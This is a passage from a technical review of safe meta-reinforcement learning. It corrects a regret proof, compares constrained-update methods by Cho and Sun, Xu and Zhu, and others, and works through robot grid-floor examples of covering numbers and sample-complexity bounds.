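$$\bar R_0\lesssim\frac{2\sqrt{c_1c_2}}{\sqrt M}\sqrt{\frac{U_{init}+\mathcal E_T}{T}+\hat V_\psi^2}+\frac{c_3}{\sqrt M}+\frac{U_{sim}}{MT}.$$

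The leading constant is $\sqrt{32|S||A|/(1-\gamma)^3}$, the same as in the corrected form of Lemma 1. The match is reassuring because both results balance the same two terms.

The appendix reaches a different answer because it drops the sum over tasks from the step-size term. It minimises $W/\kappa+\kappa(c_2M+c_4\sqrt M)$, which counts the effect of a large step in only one of the robot's $T$ tasks. The resulting $\kappa$ is too large by a factor of $\sqrt T$, and the bound seems to gain a factor of $1/\sqrt T$. With 100 tasks, the appendix's step size is ten times too large. Once the sum is restored, this step size makes the $\kappa$-dependent part of the bound about five times its minimum.

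The extra $M^{-1/4}$ comes from another slip, which replaces $\sqrt{1/(M+\sqrt M)}$ with $M^{-1/4}$. At $M=10{,}000$, the first is about 0.01 and the second is 0.1. The appendix's final formula also has $\sqrt{c_2}$ in the denominator. Since $c_2$ grows with the number of states, a larger floor would shrink that term, when it should make the guarantee worse.

SIM's own regret also needs a correction, because the appendix treats the slope of SIM's loss as a constant even though it contains $c_2M$. If SIM may choose step sizes down to order $1/\sqrt M$, as the optimum requires, $U_{sim}$ is of order $\sqrt{MT}+\sqrt M\,\mathcal E_T$. Its contribution to the average is then of order $\frac{1}{\sqrt M}\big(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}+\frac{\mathcal E_T}{T}\big)$, which is larger than the corollary's term by a factor of $\sqrt M$.

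The conference record for the paper by Khattar and colleagues contains no correction. The version they posted in May 2024 has the faster rate, and lead author Khattar's later publication list includes only the conference version.

With $\gamma=0.9$, $c_3$ is 301, so the term $c_3/\sqrt M$ falls to 10, the largest possible total, only after about 900 updates per task, and to 1 after about 90,600. On the 16-cell floor with an average divergence of 0.01, the term that similarity does reduce is about $143/\sqrt M$, less than half as large. As in the single-task bound, no choice of starting policy can reduce the estimation term $c_3/\sqrt M$, but more rounds of estimation per update can. Theorem 3.2 has no such term only because its proof uses the version of CRPO's bound that assumes exact action values.

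The slips in the proof do not affect the algorithm, since SIM finds its step size from the losses, not from the formula for $\kappa^*$. They do affect the paper's comparison with 2021 results by Kwon and colleagues on latent Markov decision processes, where tasks change without any signal to the agent. If the agent can identify each task, they obtain an average regret of order $1/\sqrt M$, which does not improve as tasks accumulate. Khattar and colleagues contrast this with their own bound, which they give as $\hat V_\psi/(M^{3/4}\sqrt T)$ when the losses are exact. After the correction, the corresponding term is $\hat V_\psi/\sqrt M$, so its remaining advantage is the factor $\hat V_\psi$, which is small only when the tasks are closely related.

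## Proofs that every adaptation step is safe

The bounds of Khattar and colleagues limit only the average violation over returned policies, which is not enough if a single violation does harm. In 1,000 buildings that allow no contact with the wet cell, an average violation of 0.001 could mean that the robot drives through the cell on every trip in one building and never in the others. Ni and Kamgarpour warn that unsafe exploration can be "costly or unacceptable" and therefore require safe exploration.

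To stay safe at every adaptation step, a robot needs a safe first policy and updates that keep that policy safe. The first attempt to build limits into the updates achieved only part of this.

### Constrained policy optimisation inside meta-learning

Cho and Sun (2023), in *Constrained Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Safety Guarantee with Differentiable Convex Programming*, use constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, as the within-task algorithm. CPO predicts the effect of an update from the advantage $A_i(s,a)=Q_i(s,a)-V_i(s)$, the extra reward or cost of an action compared with the current policy's average choice. For a current policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

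$$\Big|J_i(\pi')-J_i(\pi)-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb E_{s\sim\nu^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}[A_i(s,a)]\Big|\le\frac{2\gamma A_i^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s D_{KL}(\pi'\mid\pi)(s),$$

where $A_i^{\max}$ is the largest advantage in absolute value. The expectation covers the states that the old policy visits, so the agent can estimate it before running the new one. The right side bounds the error from ignoring that the new policy visits different states.

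With policy parameters $\theta$, each CPO update solves

$$\max_\theta\; g^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac12(\theta-\theta_k)^\top H(\theta-\theta_k)\le\rho,\quad J_1(\pi_k)-d_1+a^\top(\theta-\theta_k)\le0.$$

Here $g$ and $a$ are the gradients of the expected reward and cost advantages, and $H$ makes the quadratic term approximate the KL divergence. The update raises reward as far as it can within a small trust region of size $\rho$ while keeping a linear prediction of the cost within the limit. If no update meets both conditions, CPO takes the step in the trust region that lowers the cost most, regardless of reward.

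The cost condition omits the error on the right side of the inequality. With $\gamma=0.9$, advantages of up to 1 and a divergence of at most 0.01 in every state, that error can reach 1.8, nine times the limit of 0.2 on the six-cell floor. Cho and Sun acknowledge that updates may violate the cost limit and add a line search that shortens a step until it passes a check. The check has to rely on predictions, because measuring the true cost would require running the policy.

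The meta-learner samples five tasks at a time and runs five CPO updates in each. It then adjusts the shared starting policy to raise the average reward of the adapted policies, subject to a limit on their average cost. This requires computing how each adapted policy changes with the starting policy, which means differentiating through five successive optimisation problems. The solution of a convex problem satisfies a known set of equations, and differentiating those equations gives the change in the solution as the starting policy changes.

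Cho and Sun argue that, if the steps are small enough, the meta-learner's new starting policy performs at least as well as the adapted policies do on average, and that its cost is no higher than their average. This is not true in general. A counterexample uses two six-cell buildings, one with the wet cell to the right of the starting cell and the other with the wet cell above it. If the initial policy goes right or up with equal probability, small updates might lower the chance of entering the wet cell from 0.5 to 0.45 in each building. The adapted policies then have an average cost of 0.45, but any single policy that goes right with probability $q$ and up otherwise has costs $q$ and $1-q$, which average 0.5. No step size removes this difference, because each building has its own adapted policy but both must share the same starting policy.

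The implementation weakens the guarantee further. Cho and Sun's software could not handle the KL trust region efficiently, so they limited the ordinary distance between parameters instead, which they note can compromise monotonic improvement. The same change in parameters can produce very different KL divergences. In a two-action softmax policy, raising one action's score by 1 produces a divergence of 0.11 if the policy was evenly split, but 0.003 if it already chose that action 99% of the time.

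Ni and Kamgarpour say the method guarantees that the adapted policy meets the limits of the test task, but does not cover safe exploration. The outer constraint applies to policies after adaptation, and only on average over tasks. The starting policy may therefore break the test task's limit, and the robot then has to run unsafe policies while CPO brings the policy back within it.

### An update that stays within the limit

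Xu and Zhu keep the error term inside the constraint. From a starting policy $\phi$ in a given task, the adapted policy solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_{s\sim\nu^\phi}\Big[\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[A_0(s,a)]-\lambda D_{KL}(\pi\mid\phi)(s)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_i(\phi)+\mathbb E_{s\sim\nu^\phi}\Big[\frac{\mathbb E_{a\sim\pi}[A_i(s,a)]}{1-\gamma}+\lambda_iD_{KL}(\pi\mid\phi)(s)\Big]\le d_i+\delta_i,\quad i=1,\dots,p,$$

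where all advantages are those of $\phi$ and $\delta_i\ge0$ is a tolerance. The penalties are

$$\lambda=\frac{2\gamma\alpha A_0^{\max}}{1-\gamma},\qquad\lambda_i=\frac{2\gamma\alpha A_i^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The earlier inequality used the largest divergence in any state, whereas this problem uses an average, so the constant $\alpha$ has to be large enough to make up the difference. A value of one over the square root of the smallest visitation weight is enough.

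The solution has a closed form:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\phi(a\mid s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{A_0(s,a)-\sum_iu_iA_i(s,a)}{\eta}\Big),\qquad\eta=\lambda+(1-\gamma)\sum_iu_i\lambda_i.$$

Each multiplier $u_i\ge0$ weights one constraint in the update, and it is zero if that constraint does not restrict the update. The agent therefore has to find only $p$ multipliers, one per constraint, however many states there are.

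If the start meets the limits to within the tolerance, three guarantees follow almost at once:

- **A solution exists.** The start itself satisfies the constraint, because its average advantage and its divergence from itself are both zero.
- **The adapted policy is safe.** The left side of the constraint is at least the true cost $J_i(\pi)$, so $J_i(\pi)\le d_i+\delta_i$.
- **Reward does not fall.** The start scores zero on the objective, so the solution scores at least zero. The objective, divided by $1-\gamma$, is at most the true gain in reward, so $J_0(\pi)\ge J_0(\phi)$.

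The adapted policy again meets the limits, so the next update can start from it. By induction, every policy in the sequence is safe and none has a lower reward than the one before. Xu and Zhu call this anytime safety.

Suppose the robot on the original six-cell floor initially goes right with probability 0.1, with a cost limit of 0.2, $\alpha=1$ and no tolerance. The probability rises to 0.106 after one update, 0.132 after five and 0.194 after twelve. The cost constraint then shortens the next two steps, which bring the probability to 0.1989 and 0.19995. The robot gets within 0.0001 of the limit in fourteen updates without exceeding it, whereas CRPO, which started at 0.5, crossed the limit repeatedly. Here $\alpha=1$ is safe because the cost is exactly the probability of going right, so the prediction has no error. The general formula gives an $\alpha$ of about 10, which would make the early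 steps about ten times smaller.

From a start of 0.5, the problem has no solution because any policy far enough away to meet the limit incurs too large a penalty. The method therefore requires a safe start.

### What the agent must know about the test task

For the test task, the update uses the limits, the current policy's expected costs and visitation distribution, and the advantage of every action. Ni and Kamgarpour summarise this as an assumption that the test task is known. This assumption is strong, because an agent that knew the whole task could compute the best policy directly by linear programming, without exploring.

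The method doesn't need a full model. It uses only information about the current policy, which is safe, so the robot can collect the data without breaking a limit. But the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates. If the estimated cost of the current policy is off by at most $e_1$ and each cost advantage by at most $e_2$, the next policy can exceed the limit by up to $e_1+e_2/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 0.01 in the advantages permits an excess of 0.1, half of the limit on this floor. The user can restore safety by tightening the limit by the maximum excess beforehand, but this sacrifices some reward and requires a reliable bound on the error.

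The penalties also require $A_i^{\max}$ and $\alpha$. A user can replace them with upper bounds, which keeps the steps safe but makes them shorter.

### Training the start and the near-optimality theorem

To find a safe start, Xu and Zhu solve

$$\max_\phi\;\mathbb E_\tau\big[J_{\tau,0}(\pi_\tau)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{\tau,i}(\phi)\le d_{\tau,i}+\delta_i\;\text{ for every cost }i\text{ and every task }\tau,$$

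where $\pi_\tau$ is the policy after one update from $\phi$ in task $\tau$. The objective measures reward after adaptation, so the start itself need not earn much. The constraint applies before adaptation and in every task separately, which closes both gaps that Cho and Sun left. The closed form also lets Xu and Zhu train without second derivatives. To enforce the limits, as Ni and Kamgarpour describe the method, each gradient step addresses the task in which the current start exceeds its limit most.

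The near-optimality theorem compares the adapted policies with cautious ones. Let $\pi^*_{\tau,[\epsilon]}$ be the policy with the highest reward among those that keep every cost at or below $d_{\tau,i}-\epsilon$, and set the tolerance to $\delta_i=\frac{4\gamma\alpha A_i^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R-\epsilon$. For the best start that the training problem allows,

$$\mathbb E_\tau[J_{\tau,0}(\pi_\tau)]\ge\mathbb E_\tau\big[J_{\tau,0}(\pi^*_{\tau,[\epsilon]})\big]-\frac{4\gamma\alpha A_0^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon,$$

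$$J_{\tau,i}(\pi_\tau)-d_{\tau,i}\le\frac{4\gamma\alpha A_i^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,R-\epsilon\quad\text{for every task }\tau.$$

Both $R$ and $\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon$ measure how different the tasks are. The theorem follows in a few lines if $R$ is the largest, and $\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon$ the average, divergence from the cautious policies to a single initial policy that satisfies the training constraint. The prediction error can raise the left side of the update's constraint by at most $\lambda_iR$, and the penalty adds at most $\lambda_iR$ more. The cautious policy's cost is at most $d_{\tau,i}-\epsilon$, so with both terms added the left side is at most $d_{\tau,i}+\delta_i$, and the cautious policy satisfies the constraint. Since the update maximises the penalised reward over all policies that satisfy the constraint, the resulting policy's reward is at least the cautious policy's, apart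 from the corresponding prediction error and penalty in the reward.

The average $\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon$ resembles the task similarity $D^{*2}$ of Khattar and colleagues, but it weights states by how often the initial policy visits them, and the initial policy must be safe in every task. This safety requirement also introduces the largest divergence $R$, which one unusual task can raise for the whole family.

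The parameter $\epsilon$ sets the trade-off between safety and reward. With $\epsilon=0$, each adapted policy is compared with the task's true optimum, but it may exceed a limit by up to $\frac{4\gamma\alpha A_i^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}R$. Setting $\epsilon$ to that amount ensures that no adapted policy exceeds a limit, but the comparison is then only with policies that stay at least that far below the limit.

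With $\gamma=0.9$, $\alpha=1$ and cost advantages of up to 1, the fraction is 360. If costs cannot be negative and the limit is 0.2, a policy can stay at most 0.2 below the limit, so the strictly safe version needs $R\le0.00056$. If $R$ is larger, the cautious policies that the theorem uses for comparison do not exist. On the six-cell floor, a starting policy that moves right with probability 0.1 meets this condition only if every task's cautious policy moves right with a probability between about 0.07 and 0.13. The fourteen updates in the example did far better than this bound suggests, but the theorem is informative only for nearly identical tasks.

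The theorem's safety guarantee requires only an initial policy that meets the constraints, but its reward bound requires the best such policy, which gradient methods may not find. Later updates preserve the reward bound because none of them lowers reward, but the theorem gives no rate at which they approach the optimum. Training also checks the constraints of only a finite number of tasks, so the initial policy may violate those of a new task. Ni and Kamgarpour address this gap with reference tasks, and they avoid needing to know the test task by mixing a safe policy with less conservative ones.

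### Masking unsafe actions

Safety need not depend on the starting policy. In *All-time safety and sample-efficient meta update for online safe meta reinforcement learning*, Yuan and colleagues do not restrict which policy the robot learns. Their mask suppresses unsafe actions, so the meta-learner can choose starting parameters based on reward alone.

The longer the robot runs, the stronger the mask has to be. If the mask leaves unsafe actions a total probability of at most $\beta$ in every state, the chance of at least one unsafe action in $N$ moves is at most $N\beta$. For a robot that makes 1,000 moves a day, $\beta=0.0001$ allows a chance of up to 10% each day. Keeping the chance below 1% over a year requires a $\beta$ of about $2.7\times10^{-8}$, which is easy to achieve with a softmax policy. If the robot goes right with probability 0.2, lowering the score of that move by 7.8 reduces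 the probability to 0.0001, and lowering it by 16 reduces it to about $2.7\times10^{-8}$.

Knowing which actions to mask is harder. A new building may have its wet cell in a different place, and a mask from the last building would then forbid the wrong move. The robot also collects almost no data on masked actions, so it may never find out that one of them was safe. A mask also has to forbid actions that are harmless in themselves but leave no harmless next move, such as entering a corridor too fast to stop before the end.

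The method's other half, Follow-the-Last-Parameter-Policy, is a learned rule that uses the current task to pick starting parameters for the next one. Suppose the robot must first go up in one kind of building and right in the other, and the next building is the same kind as the current one with probability 0.9. If both kinds are equally common in the long run, the best fixed start has an average divergence of 0.069. A start that depends on the current building can reduce this to 0.033, because it can put probability 0.9 on the move that will probably be right. If the two kinds strictly alternate, such a start can reduce the divergence to zero.

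No rule based only on the current building can do better than these figures, so they are the natural standard for the regret of such an update. Learning the rule takes many tasks, since each change of building gives only one example of what comes next. Yuan and colleagues therefore use an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from data produced by earlier versions of the rule.

### When no single policy is safe everywhere

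Xu and Zhu's training problem has a solution only if some policy meets the limits of every task. Ni and Kamgarpour turn this into a formal assumption, the simultaneous Slater condition, and credit Xu and Zhu with its earlier use. It requires one policy $\pi$ and one margin $\xi>0$ such that

$$J_{\tau,i}(\pi)\le d_{\tau,i}-\xi\quad\text{for every task }\tau\text{ and every cost }i.$$

The ordinary Slater condition lets the policy differ from task to task. Ni and Kamgarpour give autonomous driving as an example of a task family that satisfies the stronger condition, if a single policy avoids all collisions in every task.

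Even with only two tasks, there may be no single policy that is safe in both. Suppose a robot reaches a fork where it has to go left or right. In one task left is safe and right costs 1, and in the other right is safe and left costs 1. Each task is easy on its own, since a policy that takes the safe branch has no cost. But a policy that goes right with probability $q$ has a cost of $q$ in the first task and $1-q$ in the second. These costs add up to 1, so with the same limit $d$ in both tasks, no policy can meet both limits if $d<0.5$. At $d=0.5$ an even split meets them with no margin, and at $d=0.6$ it has a margin of 0.1.

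The problem grows with the number of tasks. With ten branches and ten tasks, each with a different safe branch, any policy's costs across the ten tasks add up to 9, so the common limit has to be above 0.9. Khattar and colleagues do not need a single policy that meets the limit on every task, because their robot may start with an unsafe policy and they average violations only over the returned policies.

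If some action has no cost in any task and can be repeated forever, a policy that always chooses it satisfies the condition, with a margin equal to the smallest limit. The limits still have to be positive, because if costs cannot be negative and a limit is zero, no policy has a margin. Stopping is often suggested as such an action, since most robots can do it, but it is not always free of cost. For example, a car that stops on a motorway may cause an accident.

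Where stopping is safe, staying safe reduces the reward. In the two six-cell buildings used against Cho and Sun's argument, each with a cost limit of 0.2, the robot can stay in the starting cell by pushing against a wall, which gives it no cost and no reward. A less extreme policy goes right with probability 0.031, up with probability 0.031, and otherwise stays put. Its discounted cost is 0.2 in each building, exactly at the limit, and its reward is 0.326. The best policies for the individual buildings earn 0.763 and 0.9. Keeping the cost below the limit by a margin of $\xi$ reduces the reward further. A policy of this kind then earns about $1.63\,(0.2-\xi)$, which is 0.163 at a margin of 0.1.

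This policy also exploits the discount. The robot is certain to leave the cell eventually, and it drives through the wet cell half the time, but it usually waits so long that the discounted cost is very small.

Adaptation can recover much of the lost reward, but Xu and Zhu's theorem does not guarantee this. The cautious start almost never makes the best policies' moves, and it spends most of its discounted time in the starting cell. The average divergence between it and the two best policies is therefore about 2, whereas for an evenly split start, which is unsafe, the average is at most 0.069. When adaptation begins from the cautious start, the theorem's bound on the loss of reward is about 400 even with $\alpha=1$, although no policy in these buildings can earn more than 0.9.

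A policy that can remember its observations has another way to stay safe. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* lets the policy depend on both the robot's physical state and its belief, the probability that it assigns to each task given its observations so far. The safety value of an action is the probability that the robot never enters an unsafe state after taking it, averaged over that belief. The best achievable value satisfies a recursion in which it is zero in an unsafe state and otherwise equals the expected value after the next observation, if the robot then chooses its safest action. If the robot has to leave the starting cell without knowing which neighbour is wet, its safety value is 0.5. If it can use one move to look first, the value rises to 1, and the delay reduces the reward by only a tenth, to 0.656 in one building and 0.81 in the other. The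 method uses these values to filter actions. If the reward-seeking policy proposes an action whose safety value is too low, a second policy trained only for safety takes over. The theorems apply to exact beliefs and values, but the practical algorithm approximates both with neural networks, so the filter can overestimate safety and let a dangerous action through.

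## Covering arguments and lower bounds

Xu and Zhu's update is safe only if the robot knows the building it is in, and their training checks the limits in only a finite number of buildings. Ni and Kamgarpour address both problems by preparing the robot for a list of reference tasks, chosen so that almost any new task is close to one of them. In a new building, the robot starts with a policy that is safe in every reference task. It then finds out by trial, without breaking a limit, which reference task's best policy suits the building. They also prove that for some families of tasks, no method can do substantially better. But the list can be very long, even when the buildings differ only in how slippery the floor is.

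### When two tasks are close

The slack of a policy is the limit minus its expected total cost, so a policy is safe if its slack is at least zero. For tasks $\mathcal M$ and $\mathcal M'$ with rewards $r,r'$, constraint functions $c,c'$, starting distributions $\rho,\rho'$ and transition rules $P,P'$, the distance is

$$d(\mathcal M,\mathcal M')=\max\Big\{\lVert r-r'\rVert_\infty,\;\lVert c-c'\rVert_\infty,\;\lVert\rho-\rho'\rVert_{TV},\;\max_{s,a}\lVert P(\cdot\mid s,a)-P'(\cdot\mid s,a)\rVert_{TV}\Big\}.$$

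The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_\infty$ is the largest difference over all states and actions, and the total variation distance $\lVert\cdot\rVert_{TV}$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions.

The distance between two tasks is large if they differ greatly anywhere, even in places that no sensible policy would visit. For example, moving the wet cell in a six-cell building changes the cost of some moves by 1, so the distance between the two versions of the building is 1. Their task similarity $D^{*2}$ is only 0.069 because it compares optimal policies, which here differ at a single choice.

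In return, a small distance says something about every policy. If two tasks are at distance $d$, the expected reward and the slack of any policy differ between them by at most $Ld$, where

$$L=\frac1{1-\gamma}+\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The second term is large because a change in the transitions acts at every move and affects all later moves. With $\gamma=0.9$, $L$ is 190, so a policy with a slack of 0.1 in one building is certain to be safe in another only if the distance is below about 0.0005.

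The covering number $\mathcal C_r(\delta)$ is the smallest number of reference tasks needed for a task drawn from the distribution to lie within distance $r$ of at least one of them with probability at least $1-\delta$. Of the 50 buildings, 49 are identical and one has its wet cell elsewhere. With $\delta=0.05$, the covering number is 1, because the odd building makes up 2% of the family and can be left uncovered. With $\delta=0.01$, it is 2.

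### Training on reference tasks

Training, which takes place in a simulator, has five steps:

1. Draw $N$ tasks, starting with $N=(\ln\delta)^2/\delta^2$.
2. Choose the task that has the most other drawn tasks within distance $r$, and set those aside. Repeat until at most a share $3\delta$ of the tasks remains.
3. Check whether $N$ is large enough for the chosen tasks to cover the whole distribution and not just the sample. If it isn't, double $N$ and start again.
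4. For each chosen task, compute a nearly optimal policy. Also compute one policy $\pi_s$ that has a slack of at least $\xi$ in all of them, which exists under the simultaneous Slater condition.
5. For each chosen task, record the reward and slack of its own policy and of $\pi_s$.

The list contains at most about $2\,\mathcal C_r(\delta)\ln(1/\delta)$ tasks. In a new task within distance $r$ of the list, the slack of $\pi_s$ is at least $\xi-Lr$, so the robot can begin there safely.

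How much reward does the robot lose if it uses the best policy of the nearest reference task? The limits complicate the answer, because the new task's best policy may exceed the reference task's limit by up to $e=Lr$, and the reference task's solution then cannot match it. But such a policy is easy to repair. If the robot follows $\pi_s$ on a fraction $e/(\xi+e)$ of its trips, the average slack is at least zero. This costs at most $\frac{e}{\xi(1-\gamma)}$ in reward, since no total reward exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$. After adding $2e$ for the differences in reward between the two tasks, the loss is at most

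$$Lr\Big(2+\frac{1}{\xi(1-\gamma)}\Big).$$

Ni and Kamgarpour state a bound of the same form with larger constants. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=0.1$, an error of 0.001 in the slack can reduce the reward by 0.1, which is why the radius has to be so small.

### Testing without breaking a limit

The robot now enters an unknown building. Its candidate is the reference policy with the highest recorded reward, which it gives a weight of $\alpha=0$. At the start of each trip, the robot chooses the candidate with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi_s$ otherwise, and follows that policy for the whole trip. The mixture's expected reward and slack are weighted averages of the two policies' values, so the robot can predict both from the records.

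After each trip the robot compares its average reward and cost with the prediction. If either differs by more than chance and the distance $r$ can explain, the robot discards the candidate, switches to the one with the next highest recorded reward and resets $\alpha$ to 0. If both are still within that margin after enough trips, it raises $\alpha$.

The candidate from the nearest reference task passes these checks with high probability. Any candidate the robot tries before it has at least as high a recorded reward. If such a candidate earns what the records predict, it is good enough regardless of which reference task it came from; otherwise, the robot finds a mismatch and drops it. Researchers call this optimism in the face of uncertainty. Even trips at $\alpha=0$ can reveal that a candidate is wrong, because the recorded results of $\pi_s$ differ between reference tasks.

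The first increase in $\alpha$ has to allow for a terrible candidate. By then the checks have shown that the slack of $\pi_s$ is at least about half its predicted value $v$. The candidate's slack could be as low as $-1/(1-\gamma)$, so the mixture is certain to be safe if

$$(1-\alpha)\frac v2-\frac{\alpha}{1-\gamma}\ge0,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad\alpha\le\frac{v}{v+2/(1-\gamma)}.$$

With $v=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the candidate gets a weight of at most 0.005.

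Later increases can be bolder because the robot has seen what a little of the candidate does. Slack is linear in $\alpha$, so its values at zero and at the current weight limit how quickly it can fall beyond that. If we ignore errors due to $r$, the next safe weight is

$$\alpha'=\frac{3\alpha}{2+\alpha},$$

which multiplies the odds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ by 1.5. With $r=10^{-5}$ and $\xi=0.1$, the weight passes one half after about 15 further increases and levels off at 0.92. The remaining 8% stays with $\pi_s$ to absorb the error from the distance.

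The total cost of a trip can vary by as much as 10 in this example, and the robot must estimate the average to within a quarter of the predicted slack $v$. Each check therefore requires $\frac{32\ln(4K/\delta)}{(1-\gamma)^2v^2}$ trips, where $K$ is the total number planned. For $v=0.1$ this is 320,000 times a logarithm of around 30, or about ten million trips before the candidate gets its first half per cent of the weight. If the candidate has no slack of its own, the mixture's slack shrinks to 0.01 at a weight of 0.9, and the check takes a hundred times as many trips. The algorithm also starts counting again for each new candidate, although earlier trips with $\pi_s$ would be just as informative.

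Safe exploration here applies to the mixture of policies as a whole, so on one trip in 200 the robot may follow a policy that breaks the limit badly in this building.

### The regret bound and the radius

Suppose the radius satisfies $(8L+18)r\le\xi$. Theorem 4.2 then states that, with probability at least $1-26\delta-9\delta\ln\mathcal C_r(\delta)$, every mixture the robot runs is safe and its total loss of reward over $K$ trips is at most of order

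$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathcal C_r(\delta)\,K}}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\xi}+\frac{rK}{\xi(1-\gamma)^3},$$

ignoring logarithms. The loss counts only shortfalls, so a good trip cannot offset a bad one.

The square root comes from dividing the trips among the candidates. Random variation can hide a total loss of order $\sqrt n$ over $n$ trips with one candidate. For $\mathcal C$ candidates with $K/\mathcal C$ trips each, this adds up to $\mathcal C\sqrt{K/\mathcal C}=\sqrt{\mathcal CK}$. The other term is the loss from using a policy made for a slightly different building, which recurs on every trip. More trips cannot reduce that loss per trip, so a target accuracy $\varepsilon$ fixes the radius at $r=\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$. To bring the first term down to $\varepsilon$ per trip, the robot needs about $\mathcal C/(\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^4)$ trips of about $1/(1-\gamma)$ moves each. The total number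 of samples is therefore of order

$$\xi^{-2}\,\varepsilon^{-2}\,(1-\gamma)^{-5}\;\mathcal C_{\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3}(\delta).$$

The probability in the theorem includes the random draw of the building. A few buildings may lie outside the cover, and in those the guarantee does not apply, even to the first trip with $\pi_s$. In the family of 50 buildings, a cover with $\delta=0.05$ may leave out the one where the usual safe route is wet.

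### How many reference tasks

Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $\xi=\varepsilon=0.1$. The radius is then $0.1\times0.1\times0.001=10^{-5}$. Theorem 4.2 separately requires $r\le\xi/1538$, or $6.5\times10^{-5}$, so $10^{-5}$ is small enough.

Suppose the buildings differ only in the probability that a move fails and leaves the robot where it was, and that this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.5. The distance between two buildings is the difference between their failure probabilities. Each reference task covers an interval of length $2\times10^{-5}$, so the robot needs about 25,000 of them. If sideways moves and up-and-down moves fail with separate probabilities, it needs $25{,}000^2$, or about $6\times10^8$, reference tasks.

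The best model-based method that Ni and Kamgarpour cite for learning a single task from scratch under safe exploration needs on the order of $\xi^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-6}|S|^2|A|$ samples. The only difference between the two formulas is that this one has $(1-\gamma)^{-1}|S|^2|A|$ in place of the covering number. On a 7×7 grid with four moves and $\gamma=0.9$, this factor is $10\times49^2\times4\approx96{,}000$. The table ignores constants and logarithms, and its normal distributions have a standard deviation of 0.01.

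| What varies between buildings | Reference tasks, or equivalent factor | Samples in the test task |
|---|---|---|
| One failure probability, uniform on 0 to 0.5 | 25,000 | $2.5\times10^{13}$ |
| Two failure probabilities, uniform on 0 to 0.5 | 625 million | $6\times10^{17}$ |
| One failure probability, normal | 3,500 | $3.5\times10^{12}$ |
| Two failure probabilities, normal | 13 million | $1.3\times10^{16}$ |
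| Learning from scratch | 96,000 | $9.6\times10^{13}$ |

With one uniform parameter, training reduces the number of samples by a factor of about four. With two, the bound is about 6,500 times worse than without training. A concentrated distribution helps, but not enough to make up for a second parameter. Even with one parameter, the advantage depends on the accuracy $\varepsilon$, because the covering number grows as $1/\varepsilon$ while the factor for learning from scratch stays fixed. Learning from scratch has the better bound when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.026.

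With constants included, the bound on the loss from using the nearest reference policy at a radius of $10^{-5}$ is 0.19 rather than 0.1, and with the constants in the paper it is 0.77. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees accuracy only of order $\varepsilon$ and so allows for constant factors.

Training also requires very many tasks and comparisons. At 25,000 reference tasks, 95% confidence requires $\delta(26+9\ln25{,}000)\le0.05$, so $\delta$ must be about $4\times10^{-4}$. The initial sample is then about $3\times10^8$ tasks, but the check in step 3 fails until $N$ has doubled about 14 times, to roughly $5\times10^{12}$. Choosing reference tasks from that sample would take more than $10^{25}$ comparisons between pairs. For a slippery floor, a user who knows that the tasks differ in one failure probability can space 25,000 reference tasks evenly instead of sampling. Sampling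 is useful when the user doesn't know how the tasks vary, but the algorithm is then impractical at this accuracy.

### A matching lower bound

Ni and Kamgarpour's Theorem 5.1 states that some families of tasks require $\xi^{-2}\varepsilon^{-2}(1-\gamma)^{-5}\,\mathcal C$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. The learner in this theorem has more freedom than the robot. It may sample any action in any state, and it may violate the constraints while learning, as long as the policy it returns is safe and within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

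The proof adapts a construction for single constrained tasks. It can be described as a robot in a building where a branching corridor leads to $n$ rooms. In each room, one action keeps the robot in place with some probability, and the robot gains more the longer it stays. In the base task, one room is slightly better than the rest. Each other task raises the probability of staying in one other room by $\Delta$, of order $\xi\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3$, which makes that room the best. A learner that misses this change returns a policy that is unsafe or loses more than $\varepsilon$.

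To see where the formula comes from, consider how hard it is to detect the change. The robot leaves a room with a probability of order $1-\gamma$, so one observation of whether it stays has a variance of about that size. Detecting a shift of $\Delta$ takes about

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{\Delta^2}=\frac{1}{\xi^2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^5}$$

observations, which is $10^9$ in the example. Observations in one room say nothing about any other, so the learner has to repeat this in all $n$ rooms. The tasks lie further apart than the radius, so the covering number is also $n$.

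The two bounds match only for a special kind of task family. The construction needs $6n-1$ states for $n$ tasks, so the number of tasks cannot keep growing while the number of states stays fixed. A 49-cell grid has room for eight such tasks, which gives a lower bound of about $8\times10^9$ samples. This does not show that a robot on a slippery 49-cell floor needs $2.5\times10^{13}$ samples.

In fact the robot needs 10,000 times fewer samples than it would take to test candidates one by one, because every move that can fail is evidence about the failure probability, and therefore about all 25,000 reference tasks at once. Estimating a probability $p$ with a standard error of $10^{-5}$ takes $p(1-p)/10^{-10}$ such moves, which is at most $2.5\times10^9$. The robot can collect these while following $\pi_s$, provided that $\pi_s$ does not just push against a wall, and can then compute the best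 policy for the estimated value. The covering bound is pessimistic here because it does not account for what the reference tasks have in common.

The proof also requires $\delta<1/n$, so at 95% confidence it covers only families of fewer than 20 tasks. A small change to the task distribution would remove this restriction. If the base task has probability one half and the others share the rest equally, a learner with an overall failure probability of $\delta$ fails on the base task with probability at most $2\delta$. On at least half of the other tasks, it fails with probability at most $4\delta$. The counting argument then applies to those tasks.

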